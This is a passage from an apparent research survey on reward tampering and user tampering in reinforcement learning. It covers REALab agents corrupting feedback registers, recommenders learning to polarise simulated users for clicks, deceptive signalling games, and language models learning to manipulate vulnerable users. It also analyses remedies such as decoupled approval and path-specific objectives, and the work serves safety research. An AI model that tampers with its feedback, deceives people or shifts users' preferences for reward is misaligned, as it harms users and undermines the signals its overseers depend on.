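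The same split isn't possible for the policy gradient agents, because Uesato and colleagues didn't train one on ordinary rewards. Decoupling cut their tampering by two thirds but raised the return by only 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs. The approval-only agent tampered in nearly a fifth of episodes but did the task almost as well as the decoupled one, because its tampering was opportunistic. Approval-only agents gathered apples until they came across a register, then spun around with it or threw it to get a high reading, and went back to the apples. They had no incentive to look for a register or to avoid tampering with one they found.

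Myopia may be enough to prevent tampering if every opportunity to tamper lies far from the route a good agent would take. It does not help if a single action can corrupt its own score. This is possible in the two-action example, which is why approval-only training failed there in every run.

In a larger test of that kind, reported in the appendices, Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and four actions. The rewards, the effects of actions and the corruption attached to each state were all random, with the corruption scaled to be larger than the rewards. A conventional Q-learner trained without corruption served as the evaluator, and an agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the evaluator's true return. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all 1,000 problems and the approval-only version in 35%. Almost any action in these problems immediately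 changes the agent's chance of landing in a highly corrupt state, so myopia removes little of the incentive to tamper. The corruption was also designed to be additive and query-independent, so the experiment tests the theorem only under its own assumptions.

In Seek-Avoid, the simpler REALab task, decoupling did not reduce tampering. Approval-only agents tampered in only 1% of episodes under both algorithms, so there was little tampering to prevent. Decoupled agents tampered in 3% of episodes with Q-learning and 1% with the policy gradient. With the policy gradient, the approval-only agent earned slightly more than the decoupled one, 14.4 compared with 13.7.

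But Uesato and colleagues trained the Seek-Avoid evaluator differently, with a penalty for tampering computed from the true and observed rewards. An evaluator that disapproves of tampering can be enough to stop a myopic agent from tampering, so the task provides little evidence about decoupling. They added the penalty because evaluators trained without it often tampered on this task, and so did the agents that learned from their approval. This looks like a separate problem from the one that decoupling solves. Decoupling stops the agent from gaining by corrupting the evaluator's judgment, but if an uncorrupted evaluator approves of actions that disturb the registers, the agent will still learn to take them.

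| Test | What the comparison measures | Approval only | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action example, Q-learning | Runs favouring the right action | 0% | 98% |
| 1,000 random problems, policy gradient | Problems solved | 35% | 100% |
| Unlock Door, policy gradient | Episodes with tampering | 18% | 6% |
| Seek-Avoid, policy gradient | Episodes with tampering | 1% | 1% |

The practical benefit of decoupling therefore depends on how much a single action can do. In REALab an action is a small movement, and it takes several to displace a block. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve much larger actions, such as an instruction to a subordinate system, partly because people find those easier to judge. One such action could set off a long sequence of steps that ends in tampering. Myopia would then protect less, so decoupling would matter more. That argument seems right,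 but larger actions probably also give an agent more ways to change the evaluator's opinion of one particular kind of action, and decoupling doesn't cover that case.

### What the experiments leave open

REALab is an easy test of the query-independence assumption. Moving the base block, the most rewarding way to tamper, shifts every later reading equally, whichever action the query was about. An agent has no comparably simple way to raise only the scores of queries about tampering. Uesato and colleagues say that the assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab and take the good results as a hint that decoupling tolerates some violations, but the violations seem mild. A fairer trial would need self-aggrandising actions, which neither the 3D tasks nor the random problems include. The experimenter could then vary how often the agent takes these actions at the start and look for the threshold that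 the arithmetic predicts.

The evaluator was also better than any a designer is likely to have. It was a network trained beforehand on the true rewards, so somebody had to solve each task with secure feedback before the approval agents could learn it. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can learn a known solution through a channel it can corrupt, not whether approval can teach a task that nobody has solved. The agent also couldn't influence the evaluator's views, only the record of them, because the network was fixed and only its output passed through the blocks.

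Even this evaluator's scores weren't quite right, because they approximate how well things would go if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, and a learner doesn't. An action that sets up a difficult manoeuvre should score high for an expert and low for a beginner who will fail to complete it. Ideally, approval would track the agent's ability as it improves, but Uesato and colleagues point out that people may find it unnatural to give feedback this way. People may also find it harder to judge a query action than a taken one, since they have to imagine what would have followed.

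The approval agents varied little between their two training runs, so the differences on Unlock Door are probably real, but two runs are too few to reveal a failure as rare as the one that appeared in 2% of runs of the simple example. Training took roughly 100 million steps, each requiring a judgment. A network can easily provide that many, but a person making one judgment per second without a break would need about three years. Uesato and colleagues studied behaviour only after training had settled, and they didn't try to reduce the amount of feedback used.

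Another limitation is that the convergence proof covers only agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action, whereas a neural network generalises from the situations it has seen. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent that never benefited from tampering in training could still tamper in new situations.

Later work on language models, such as *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, has made more use of feedback on individual actions than of the separate query. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and inoculation prompting (telling a model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable), but it doesn't cover decoupled approval. One likely reason is that developers often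 score coding models by running their code against automatic tests. Decoupled approval needs an evaluator who can judge an action that nobody has carried out, and a test suite can't do that.

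## Do recommenders rewarded for clicks learn to polarise simulated users?

The agents in REALab raised their scores by corrupting a record. A recommender that earns a point per click can raise its score without corrupting the record, by changing users' opinions so that they really do click more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning might choose posts partly for this long-term effect. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021; final version 2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, called this user tampering and built a small simulation to test whether an ordinary learner would discover it. Their learner polarised most of its simulated users, although it gained little by doing so and relied on a rule of human behaviour that they had written into the program.

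### Hidden opinions in the diagram

A recommender usually has only a record of what it showed its users and how they responded. Evans and Kasirzadeh illustrate what this record leaves out with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click if the recommender next shows them an article about federal politics.

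Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore add a hidden variable, θ, to the causal influence diagram for recommendation to represent the opinions and interests that a user's recorded behaviour doesn't capture. As in Everitt and colleagues' diagram, a path runs from the recommendations through the user's later opinions to her clicks, so the recommender can have an instrumental control incentive over those opinions. Rewarding a more detailed measure than clicks, such as the time a user spends on an article, adds variables to the diagram but leaves this path in place.

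They call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender can change the user's opinions and that change can raise the recommender's expected reward. They say a learned policy *exploits* user tampering if it differs from the policy the recommender would have learned had its recommendations not changed opinions.

The first property is very common. Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that any recommender has it if it can learn how today's post affects the success of later ones and counts engagement as success. The second is more demanding. A recommender that shows a left-wing user the left-wing posts she already likes isn't exploiting tampering if it would have shown her the same posts anyway, however much further left she drifts. Exploitation also doesn't have to involve politics. In one of their hypothetical cases, a recommender shows people basketball posts so that they will later respond to a basketball-themed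 drinks advert.

### Thirty posts and five users

In the simulation, an episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, the recommender chooses a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns 1 point if the user clicks. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts for almost as much as one at the start. The program picks one of five users at random for each training episode, with these initial chances of clicking:

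| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random "polarisation factor" between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped this chance at 0.75 because users who click on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic. These are the only changes in users' opinions, so the centrist's opinions stay fixed.

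The learner used the simple form of Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of the value of each action in each state. A state consists of six counts, the numbers of posts shown and clicked from each source, giving just under two million possible states. Commercial systems use neural networks, but Evans and Kasirzadeh avoided them because simple Q-learning provably converges to the best policy, whereas a deep learner might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would bring more reward.

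Strictly, the proof requires the state to contain everything that affects the next click, and the story of Alice and Bob shows that the state doesn't. In this simulation, the counts probably come close enough to meeting this requirement, since they include how many opposing posts the user has seen.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Evans and Kasirzadeh then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. It showed the two left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they were least likely to click on. For the remaining half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. The policy did the reverse with right-wing users. Several rounds of retraining produced the same policy with small variations.

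This meets the definition of exploitation. If opinions were fixed, a recommender that had identified a user as left-wing would gain nothing by showing them right-wing posts for a quarter of the episode.

The centrist user is a rough control, because the program gives the recommender no way to influence them. With this user, the policy had no polarising phase and showed posts roughly in proportion to the user's initial preferences.

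The three phases also appeared with four users who were not in the training population. One was an extreme left-winger with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts, and another liked posts from both wings but hardly ever clicked on centrist ones. So the recommender had learned to recognise leanings from clicks and hadn't just memorised the five training users. But the new users followed the same polarising rule as the training users, so we can't tell from this test how the policy would do with users who react differently.

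### When does losing clicks pay?

Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks on average. Under the polarising rule, it also raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.4 × 1.055 = 0.422, so every later left-wing post gets an extra 0.022 clicks on average. Since 0.3 ÷ 0.022 is about 13.6, tampering with her preferences by showing the first right-wing post increases expected total clicks if at least 14 left-wing posts follow.

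The recommender makes up its loss slightly sooner with the moderate-left user, after 13 posts, because it loses only 0.2 clicks. So in this simulation, tampering can be worthwhile even when the user isn't a committed partisan.

The incentive to tamper also depends on the discount factor, γ. With 30 posts, tampering with the strong-left user increases the recommender's discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.94, so a myopic recommender would have no incentive to do it.

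If the recommender could identify the strong-left user from the start, it could show her ten right-wing posts and then 20 left-wing ones. She would click about 14.6 times on average, compared with 12 for left-wing posts throughout. But it has to identify her first, and after seven profiling posts, 23 remain. Showing only left-wing posts from then on gets 9.2 clicks, while the best alternative, showing seven or eight right-wing posts first, gets 10.0. Those seven or eight posts are very close to the quarter of the episode that the learned policy spent on polarising.

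These totals for the strong-left user come from the simulation's rules rather than from its published runs, and they assume that profiling is an even mix of centrist and left-wing posts:

| Policy | Expected clicks in 30 posts |
|---|---|
| User known: left-wing posts only | 12.0 |
| User known: 10 right-wing, then 20 left-wing | 14.6 |
| 7 profiling, then 23 left-wing | 11.0 |
| 7 profiling, 8 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.8 |
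| 10 random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |

The last row is close to a crude baseline in Evans and Kasirzadeh's experiment. The baseline recommends at random for the first third of the episode, then always picks the source with the best average so far. (The 11.7 is calculated as if it always picked correctly, so its real average would be lower.) It earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They argue that this makes the result more worrying, because the learner kept converging on polarisation even though a policy that doesn't aim at it would have done about as well.

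This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tampering, though, because the baseline also polarises users. Ten random posts include about three right-wing ones, enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to about 0.48. Evans and Kasirzadeh mention that the baseline may make a few polarising recommendations by chance. The difference between 11.0 and 11.8 clicks, or about 7%, is a better measure of what tampering adds.

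The 7% gain from tampering was enough for a learner that could try everything many times to learn to tamper, but a learner with noisier data and less practice might not. Because the gain was small, a platform in this simulated world would also lose little by giving up tampering.

### How much depends on the rule?

Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the polarising rule into the program as an assumption about people. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation among social media users, but they call their version a significant simplification. The recommender was rewarded for clicks and learned to use the rule by trial and error, without being instructed to.

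Still, the rule makes tampering unusually easy. An opposing post affects the user even if she ignores it, and the effect never fades. Users can't leave the platform, even after eight unwelcome posts in a row. Polarisation also makes a user more likely to click overall, since she clicks more on posts from her own side and no less on the others.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by Evans and Kasirzadeh's work, changed most of these assumptions. Each user has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each post has a position on the same scale. A post less than 1 away moves the user's belief toward it, and a post further away moves the belief in the opposite direction. These shifts grow as the user clicks more, which represents growing trust in the platform. A user who sees too many posts she doesn't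 click on may leave, and the recommender then loses a point. The recommender is a deep Q-network, and an episode can last up to 500 posts.

Sparr's recommender didn't learn to polarise users when it earned a point for any click. It shifted beliefs only slightly on average, and they clustered around −0.5 and 0.25, close to the peaks of the starting distribution. Sparr notes that this could count as a slight increase in polarisation because the two camps were further apart on average, but fewer users held extreme views. Users clicked on 60% of its recommendations, compared with 61% for a hand-written policy that sampled a user's tastes for 25 posts and then repeated whatever had worked best.

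The deep learner could shift simulated users' views when the reward required it. Sparr trained a second one that earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts. It first showed many users posts close to their own views, which increased their engagement, and then switched to extreme posts. Most users who stayed ended up near −0.8 or 0.8, though nearly half of those who started in the centre quit the platform. Sparr trained this recommender for much longer than the clicks-only one, but stopped training that one because it was no longer improving.

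By the path test, Sparr's clicks-only recommender did have an incentive to shift preferences, since recommendations affect beliefs and beliefs affect clicks. Sparr explains the result by saying it had none, but the incentive was probably very weak. In Sparr's simulation the chance of a click depends on how close the post is to the user's belief, so a moderate who sees moderate posts is about as easy to please as an extremist who sees extreme ones. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's, a polarised user can click nearly twice as often as before. Whether a recommender that maximises clicks has a reason to polarise people seems to depend mainly on whether polarised people are easier to please, which neither simulation can establish.

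### Later simulations

In the final version of their paper, Evans and Kasirzadeh called for tests with deep Q-learning, longer episodes and more realistic users. Sparr's thesis had already tried all three, with the mixed result described above. Since then, nobody seems to have shown a deep learner discovering the three phases when rewarded only for clicks.

Much of the later work addresses different questions. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning to steer simulated opinions toward a chosen target at the lowest cost. This shows that the opinions in their model can be steered, but the learner is rewarded for steering them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues study compulsive use rather than changed opinions. They use computational neuroscience to model users' psychology in more detail, and train one module of a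 recommender to maximise engagement while another discourages excessive sessions. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) replaces hand-written users with language models, which can generate counterarguments, but it compares fixed recommendation rules, so no recommender can learn to tamper with users.

The closest evidence to a confirmation comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that language models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to identify the few users who were open to manipulation. Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender similarly profiled users before polarising them.

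### Why cures for reward tampering don't carry over

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that most remedies for reward tampering don't work on user tampering. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the agent could rewrite the function that gave it points. The recommender's reward function never changes, since a click earns 1 point before and after the user becomes polarised. Polarisation changes how the user responds to a post, which in a Markov decision process is part of the transition function, the rule for how actions change the state.

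Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't remove the incentive to polarise users. A recommender that scores possible futures with its present reward function still gives a higher score to the future in which a polarised user clicks more, because that function counts every click.

Decoupled approval doesn't fit well either. It protects against corrupted feedback, but these clicks are genuine, and a platform can't observe whether a user would have clicked on a post it never showed her. Training the recommender myopically would remove the incentive, as the arithmetic above suggests, but planning ahead is the reason for using reinforcement learning.

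Whether a case counts as tampering with rewards or with transitions depends partly on what the reward is supposed to represent. Kumar and colleagues counted hooking a user on games as corrupted feedback because they took the true reward to be what she wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a person's preferences a parameter of the reward function, so she can value the same event differently after they change. On that view, polarising a user changes the reward function, and the designer has to decide which of her preferences should count. Evans and Kasirzadeh's version better describes a platform whose only goal is clicks.

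An early version of their paper concluded that safe and commercially viable recommenders based entirely on reinforcement learning were unlikely. The final version urges significant caution until someone develops designs that protect against user tampering. It suggests combining a separate model for each group with a stake in the recommendations, and using reinforcement learning for all except the one that represents users' engagement. This may only move the problem to the other models. In another of their hypothetical cases, a recommender turns uninterested users into fans of a singer because fans engage more. A model that plans ahead on the singer's behalf would have the same incentive to do so.

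They allow one partial exception, for an agent that ignores time inconsistency, like the grid-world agent that had no reason to avoid correction. A recommender of this kind could plan as though its user's opinions would stay the same, so it would have no incentive to polarise her. But it would need a model of how she would click if her opinions didn't change. Simple Q-learning has no such model, and it learns from sequences of clicks in which the opinions did change. Path-specific objectives instead build the assumption of unchanged opinions into the score.

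## Does ignoring effects on preferences keep a recommender from shifting them?

In simulation, a recommender that isn't rewarded for changing its users' preferences still changes them, but less than one that is. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, who used a path-specific objective. In this case, the objective scores each action as if users' preferences had developed as they would have after some default action.

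### Scoring posts against opinions they didn't change

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, a recommender can polarise a strongly left-wing user by showing her ten right-wing posts and then 20 left-wing ones. This gets about 14.6 clicks, compared with 12 if all 30 posts are left-wing. If plans are instead scored with her chances of clicking fixed at their starting values, 0.1 for right-wing posts and 0.4 for left-wing ones, the polarising plan scores 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9. The recommender then has no reason to choose it, because showing only left-wing posts still scores 12.

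In general, the score of an action a is

score(a) = U(π, a, Z_ā) − U(π, ā).

U is the total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and ā is the default action. Z_ā is the course the delicate state would have taken after ā. Farquhar and colleagues call everything outside the delicate state the robust state, and it responds to a as usual. The subtracted term is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest.

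In the causal influence diagram, this removes the arrows into the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state. The arrows from the robust state must be removed because a recommender could change a user's opinions indirectly, for example by getting her to spend more time on the platform. Then no directed path runs from the action through her opinions to the score, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive over those opinions.

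The designer still has to fill in Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways. A default policy, such as recommending at random, gives the opinions that this policy would have produced. An assumed rule describes how opinions usually develop. The simplest option is to freeze them at a recorded value. For the strong-left user, the choices work out as follows (the 1% rule is only an illustration):

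| Opinions used in the score | Chance of clicking on a left-wing post after ten posts |
|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 0.40 |
| Assumed rule: left-wing interest grows 1% per post | 0.44 |
| Default policy: random recommendations | 0.48 |
| Her actual opinions, after ten left-wing posts | 0.40 |
| Her actual opinions, after ten right-wing posts | 0.68 |

The recommender gains nothing by polarising the user, because the three baseline figures are the same whatever it shows her. Replacing them with her actual opinions, which depend on what it shows, turns the objective back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

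Farquhar and colleagues regard the default policy as the most principled choice, but it requires a simulation good enough to predict how opinions would have developed. It can also make an agent ignore real changes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues noticed this in a related design, where the agent uses the reward function it would have had under a safe policy. If the user corrects the reward function in a way she wouldn't have under that policy, the agent may disregard the correction. Similarly, if a user changes her mind for good reasons, a recommender with a default-policy baseline could keep choosing content to suit the opinions she would have had under the default policy.

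Current-reward-function optimisation is freezing with the reward function as the delicate state. Freezing has had little direct testing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed what optimal agents would do in the world of rocks and diamonds, but didn't train any. Opryshko and colleagues tested a practical version for reward functions in 2026, with the good results described earlier. For users' preferences, the main test is one arm of Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment.

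### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrated the objective with a small example before turning to recommenders. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way leaves the ice cream worth only 1 on arrival. Taking the short way makes it worth 10, but a person is blocking the path. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing itself but opens the short way.

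The ordinary agent pushes the person aside and takes the short way, scoring a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it calculates as if that position will stay at its current value. When the person is on the path, it therefore calculates that the short way would score nothing even after a push, and it takes the long way for a score of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushes the person by accident. The person is now in the river, the frozen value is updated to match, and the agent takes the short way. This agent averages 1.43. (The payoffs imply 1.30 if the random action can be any of the three, and 1.45 if it is always one of the two the agent didn't choose, so 1.43 is probably an average over simulated runs.)

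Farquhar and colleagues scored the agents by what the designer really wanted, subtracting 11 for each push. The ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1, and a slightly random version of the path-specific agent 0.9. The example stands in for cases where nobody can write down a penalty for pushing, although a simple penalty would have worked here.

The agent adapts only because it freezes the person's position at the current value. If it always used the starting value, it would take the long way even when a shorter path was open. The example also shows that the agent is indifferent to its effect on the person. If the push itself earned a small bonus, the path-specific agent would collect it and leave the person in the river.

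### A hidden incentive in a recommender

The recommender experiment used a simulator from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, in which David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied learners that change their own future inputs. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner does not act on it, even with plenty of capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive without changing the performance measure.

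The change studied was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Even if each learner optimizes only for its current step, the selection also depends on the consequences of its earlier actions.

The first tests for this effect used two very simple problems. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the randomness from the other number at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way predicted zero for both, as intended. With population-based training and a large population, learners often made the bad prediction, which gave them an easier problem later.

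The other problem was the game of cooperating or defecting described earlier, in which a myopic learner should defect. Ordinary policy gradient training produced defectors. But population-based training copies the learners with the highest rewards, and these are often cooperators, because a steady cooperator earns 0 per step and a steady defector earns −0.5. Cooperation became common when populations were large and selection was frequent, even though every learner had a discount factor of 0.

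Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates has moved on by the time the benefit arrives, so the benefit goes to a competitor. This brought both problems back to nearly the same results as ordinary training, although with only ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Swapping also cured the Q-learners that had cooperated despite being myopic. (That failure appeared in 10 of 30 runs, and only from a starting point chosen to bring it about.)

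The recommender simulator has ten types of user and ten types of article. The more loyal a user type is, the more often its members arrive. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts what the user will click on and places one article at the top of the page. Seeing that article increases the user's interest in its topic by 0.003, and the program then rescales all her interests to keep their overall size the same. Her loyalty also changes by 0.03 times her interest in the topic.

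Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the user population, and ran 20 trials with and without selection every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, selection produced more drift above 60% accuracy and less below it, so better predictions don't fully explain the extra drift.

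With selection, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to this problem because the copies of the population diverge, so swapping keeps moving a recommender to users who need different recommendations.

### Less drift at similar accuracy

Farquhar and colleagues kept this simulator and treated users' interests as delicate. They still used population-based training to choose which recommenders to copy, but scored the recommenders as if users' interests had followed a baseline. They tried all three kinds of baseline: interests frozen at the start, interests that uniformly random recommendations would have produced, and a rule under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step. The test covered 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, and computing the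 new score added less than 15% to training time.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection, at similar accuracy. The random-policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Farquhar and colleagues published the drift only as curves, so the reduction is clear but its exact size isn't available.

Context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later it led to more drift. Moving between user populations kept the recommenders from overfitting to any one population, which eventually made their recommendations more accurate. In this simulator, more accurate recommendations shift users' interests faster.

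A designer could avoid the incentive more simply by not using population-based training, but selection made training faster and more accurate in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The path-specific score lets a designer keep selection without rewarding the shifts. The test was narrow, because the recommenders were small networks trained to predict the next click and the incentive came only from the selection step. Nobody appears to have tried the objective on a recommender that plans a long sequence of posts, like Evans and Kasirzadeh's.

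Users' loyalties drifted about as fast under this objective as before. Farquhar and colleagues had chosen not to label loyalty as delicate, because they thought a recommender may fairly build it by giving good service. Krueger and colleagues also worried about recommenders that drive away users who are hard to predict, and a designer who shares that worry would have to label loyalty as delicate too.

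There is no formula for drawing this line. Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why a designer might be unable or unwilling to write a reward for part of the world. There may be no defensible way to rank its possible states, as with political views, or the designer may not trust herself to describe a ranking. An agent might be able to rewrite the reward. The law might forbid rewarding an agent for influencing that part of the world, as with the market price of an asset. Or another system might rely on that part as an independent measure of the agent's performance.

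### Drift that nobody aimed for

Interests drifted in this simulator even when the recommendations were random. Every article makes its topic more interesting to whoever sees it, so any recommender has some effect. A random recommender spreads these small increases over all ten topics, while an accurate one keeps adding to the same few. Good predictions therefore cause drift as a side effect, and removing the incentive to shift interests doesn't prevent it.

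The simulated users therefore lack the stability of the puzzle box, which survives clumsy handling. Whether real people's preferences are stable in this way is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues describe a worrying case in which the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise her. A recommender that ignores its effect on her views would still show her that content, because she clicks on it most given her current views. One such example is enough to show that a system is unstable.

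The experiment supports the conclusion that a path-specific objective can remove the part of the drift that a learner would otherwise produce because drift increases its reward. How much drift remains depends on the users and their preferences.

### Serving the wrong preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change, and found that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This raises a more basic criticism of path-specific baselines, because two of the eight objectives correspond closely to them. One scores everything by the user's initial preferences, and the other by the preferences she would have had without the system.

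In one example, a system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. He rates being shown them at −100 before he becomes a believer and +100 afterwards. If the designer freezes his preferences before he becomes a believer, the system doesn't show him any, which seems right. But if Bob is already a believer when the designer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow lost interest, the system would try to revive it. Recording his preferences again from time to time may not help, since he would repeat that he wants more. This is a practical concern for platforms because an earlier recommender may already have partly shaped their existing users' tastes.

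Judging outcomes by a person's present preferences can also lead the person to lose those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that scores his future by his present ambition would encourage him to write, and to keep writing after he had come to dislike it. Scoring his future by what he would have wanted without the assistant has the same problem, because he would have kept his ambition.

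This doesn't contradict the path test. Derek's later dislike of poetry adds nothing to the assistant's reward, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive over his preferences, and the change is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how preferences develop compared with the system doing nothing. The two groups describe the same gap in different terms, and Derek's preferences are not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

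Carroll and colleagues also considered forbidding influence outright by allowing only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Under this rule, the only optimal policy in most of their examples was to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes less strict limits on how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline.

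All of these proposals need a baseline for what would have happened without the system, which is hard to define for a recommender. An empty page, posts in chronological order and random posts would each affect users differently. *Constructive Alignment* adds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Carroll and colleagues accept that what counts as doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be especially careful where it is hardest to define.

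### When influence is the job

A path-specific objective removes the incentive for good influence as well as bad. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested this in two small games in which one player sends a signal and another responds.

In the first game, the signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. It gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The other player attacks only if it sees a retreat. An honest signaller averages 2.8 points, because it retreats when weak and is attacked. One that always defends averages 2.9, and an ordinary learner found this deceptive policy. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the causal link from the signal to the other player's decision during training. The signaller then had nothing to gain by bluffing,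 so it learned to be honest.

In the second game, the signaller knows a number from 0 to 2 and the other player has to guess it. The signaller usually scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it can score more by misleading the other player. Removing the same arrow left the signaller with nothing to learn, because it could score only by influencing the guess. It stopped deceiving the other player but didn't tell the truth either.

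Sahbane and colleagues got honest signals in both games with a different method, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail. This was feasible because the games lasted one step and they could test every possible situation. The method also has to start from a policy known to be safe. The second game is more troubling for a recommender, because a news service is supposed to change what its readers believe, and an objective that treats all their beliefs as delicate would give it no credit for informing them.

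### Why an experiment can't measure the score

Another problem on a real platform is that even a perfect experiment may be unable to measure a path-specific score over several steps. For example, a recommender might be considering one post when the default is another. Each post would bring half of all users back to the site the next day. A user who comes back develops an interest in politics, and she then clicks on a political article if she is there to see it.

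To score the post under consideration, the designer needs to know whether each user would return after seeing it, because users who don't return can't click. The score also uses the interests the user would have had after the default post, which depend on whether they would have returned after seeing that one. If each post brings back half of the users, the score is 0.5 clicks per user when both bring back the same people, 0 when they bring back opposite halves, and 0.25 when the two returns are unrelated. An experiment that shows each user only one of the posts can't distinguish these cases, because half of the users return in all three.

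The calculation needs two different values of the same variable, the user's return, for two different routes to the click. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl derived the graphical conditions under which experiments can determine a path-specific effect in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that, with no hidden variables, experiments can do so if and only if the graph contains no recanting witness. (Farquhar and colleagues print this condition backwards but draw the correct conclusion from it.) The graph for a recommender that plans several steps ahead almost always contains a recanting witness, because what happens after the first post affects both later clicks and later preferences. The problem disappears if the objective covers only a single step.

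Extra assumptions can determine the score. In the illustration, the score is 0.25 if the two returns are assumed to be unrelated, and between 0 and 0.5 if nothing is assumed. But no randomised experiment can check an assumption about how one person's responses to two different posts are related, because she sees only one of them first. Work in statistics up to 2026 still relies on such assumptions. For example, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes a standard approach that assumes certain variables are independent across hypothetical worlds.

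A simulator avoids the difficulty because it can run the same user twice, with the same random numbers, and observe both returns. On a real platform, the designer would have to use a model of the user. Even if that model were inaccurate, the recommender would have no incentive to shift anyone's preferences, provided that the preferences the model fills in don't depend on what the recommender does. But the recommender would be serving preferences that the user may never have had.

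## Can preference shifts be predicted and penalised before a recommender is deployed?

A path-specific objective avoids rewarding a recommender for changing users' preferences, but it doesn't account for where those preferences end up. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting preference shifts before a recommender is deployed and penalising those that look suspicious. In their simulation, the penalty greatly reduced such shifts. The predictions correctly placed penalised recommenders above unpenalised ones, but overrated the worst ones. Apparently, nobody has yet tried the whole method on data from a real platform.

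### Learning preferences from choices

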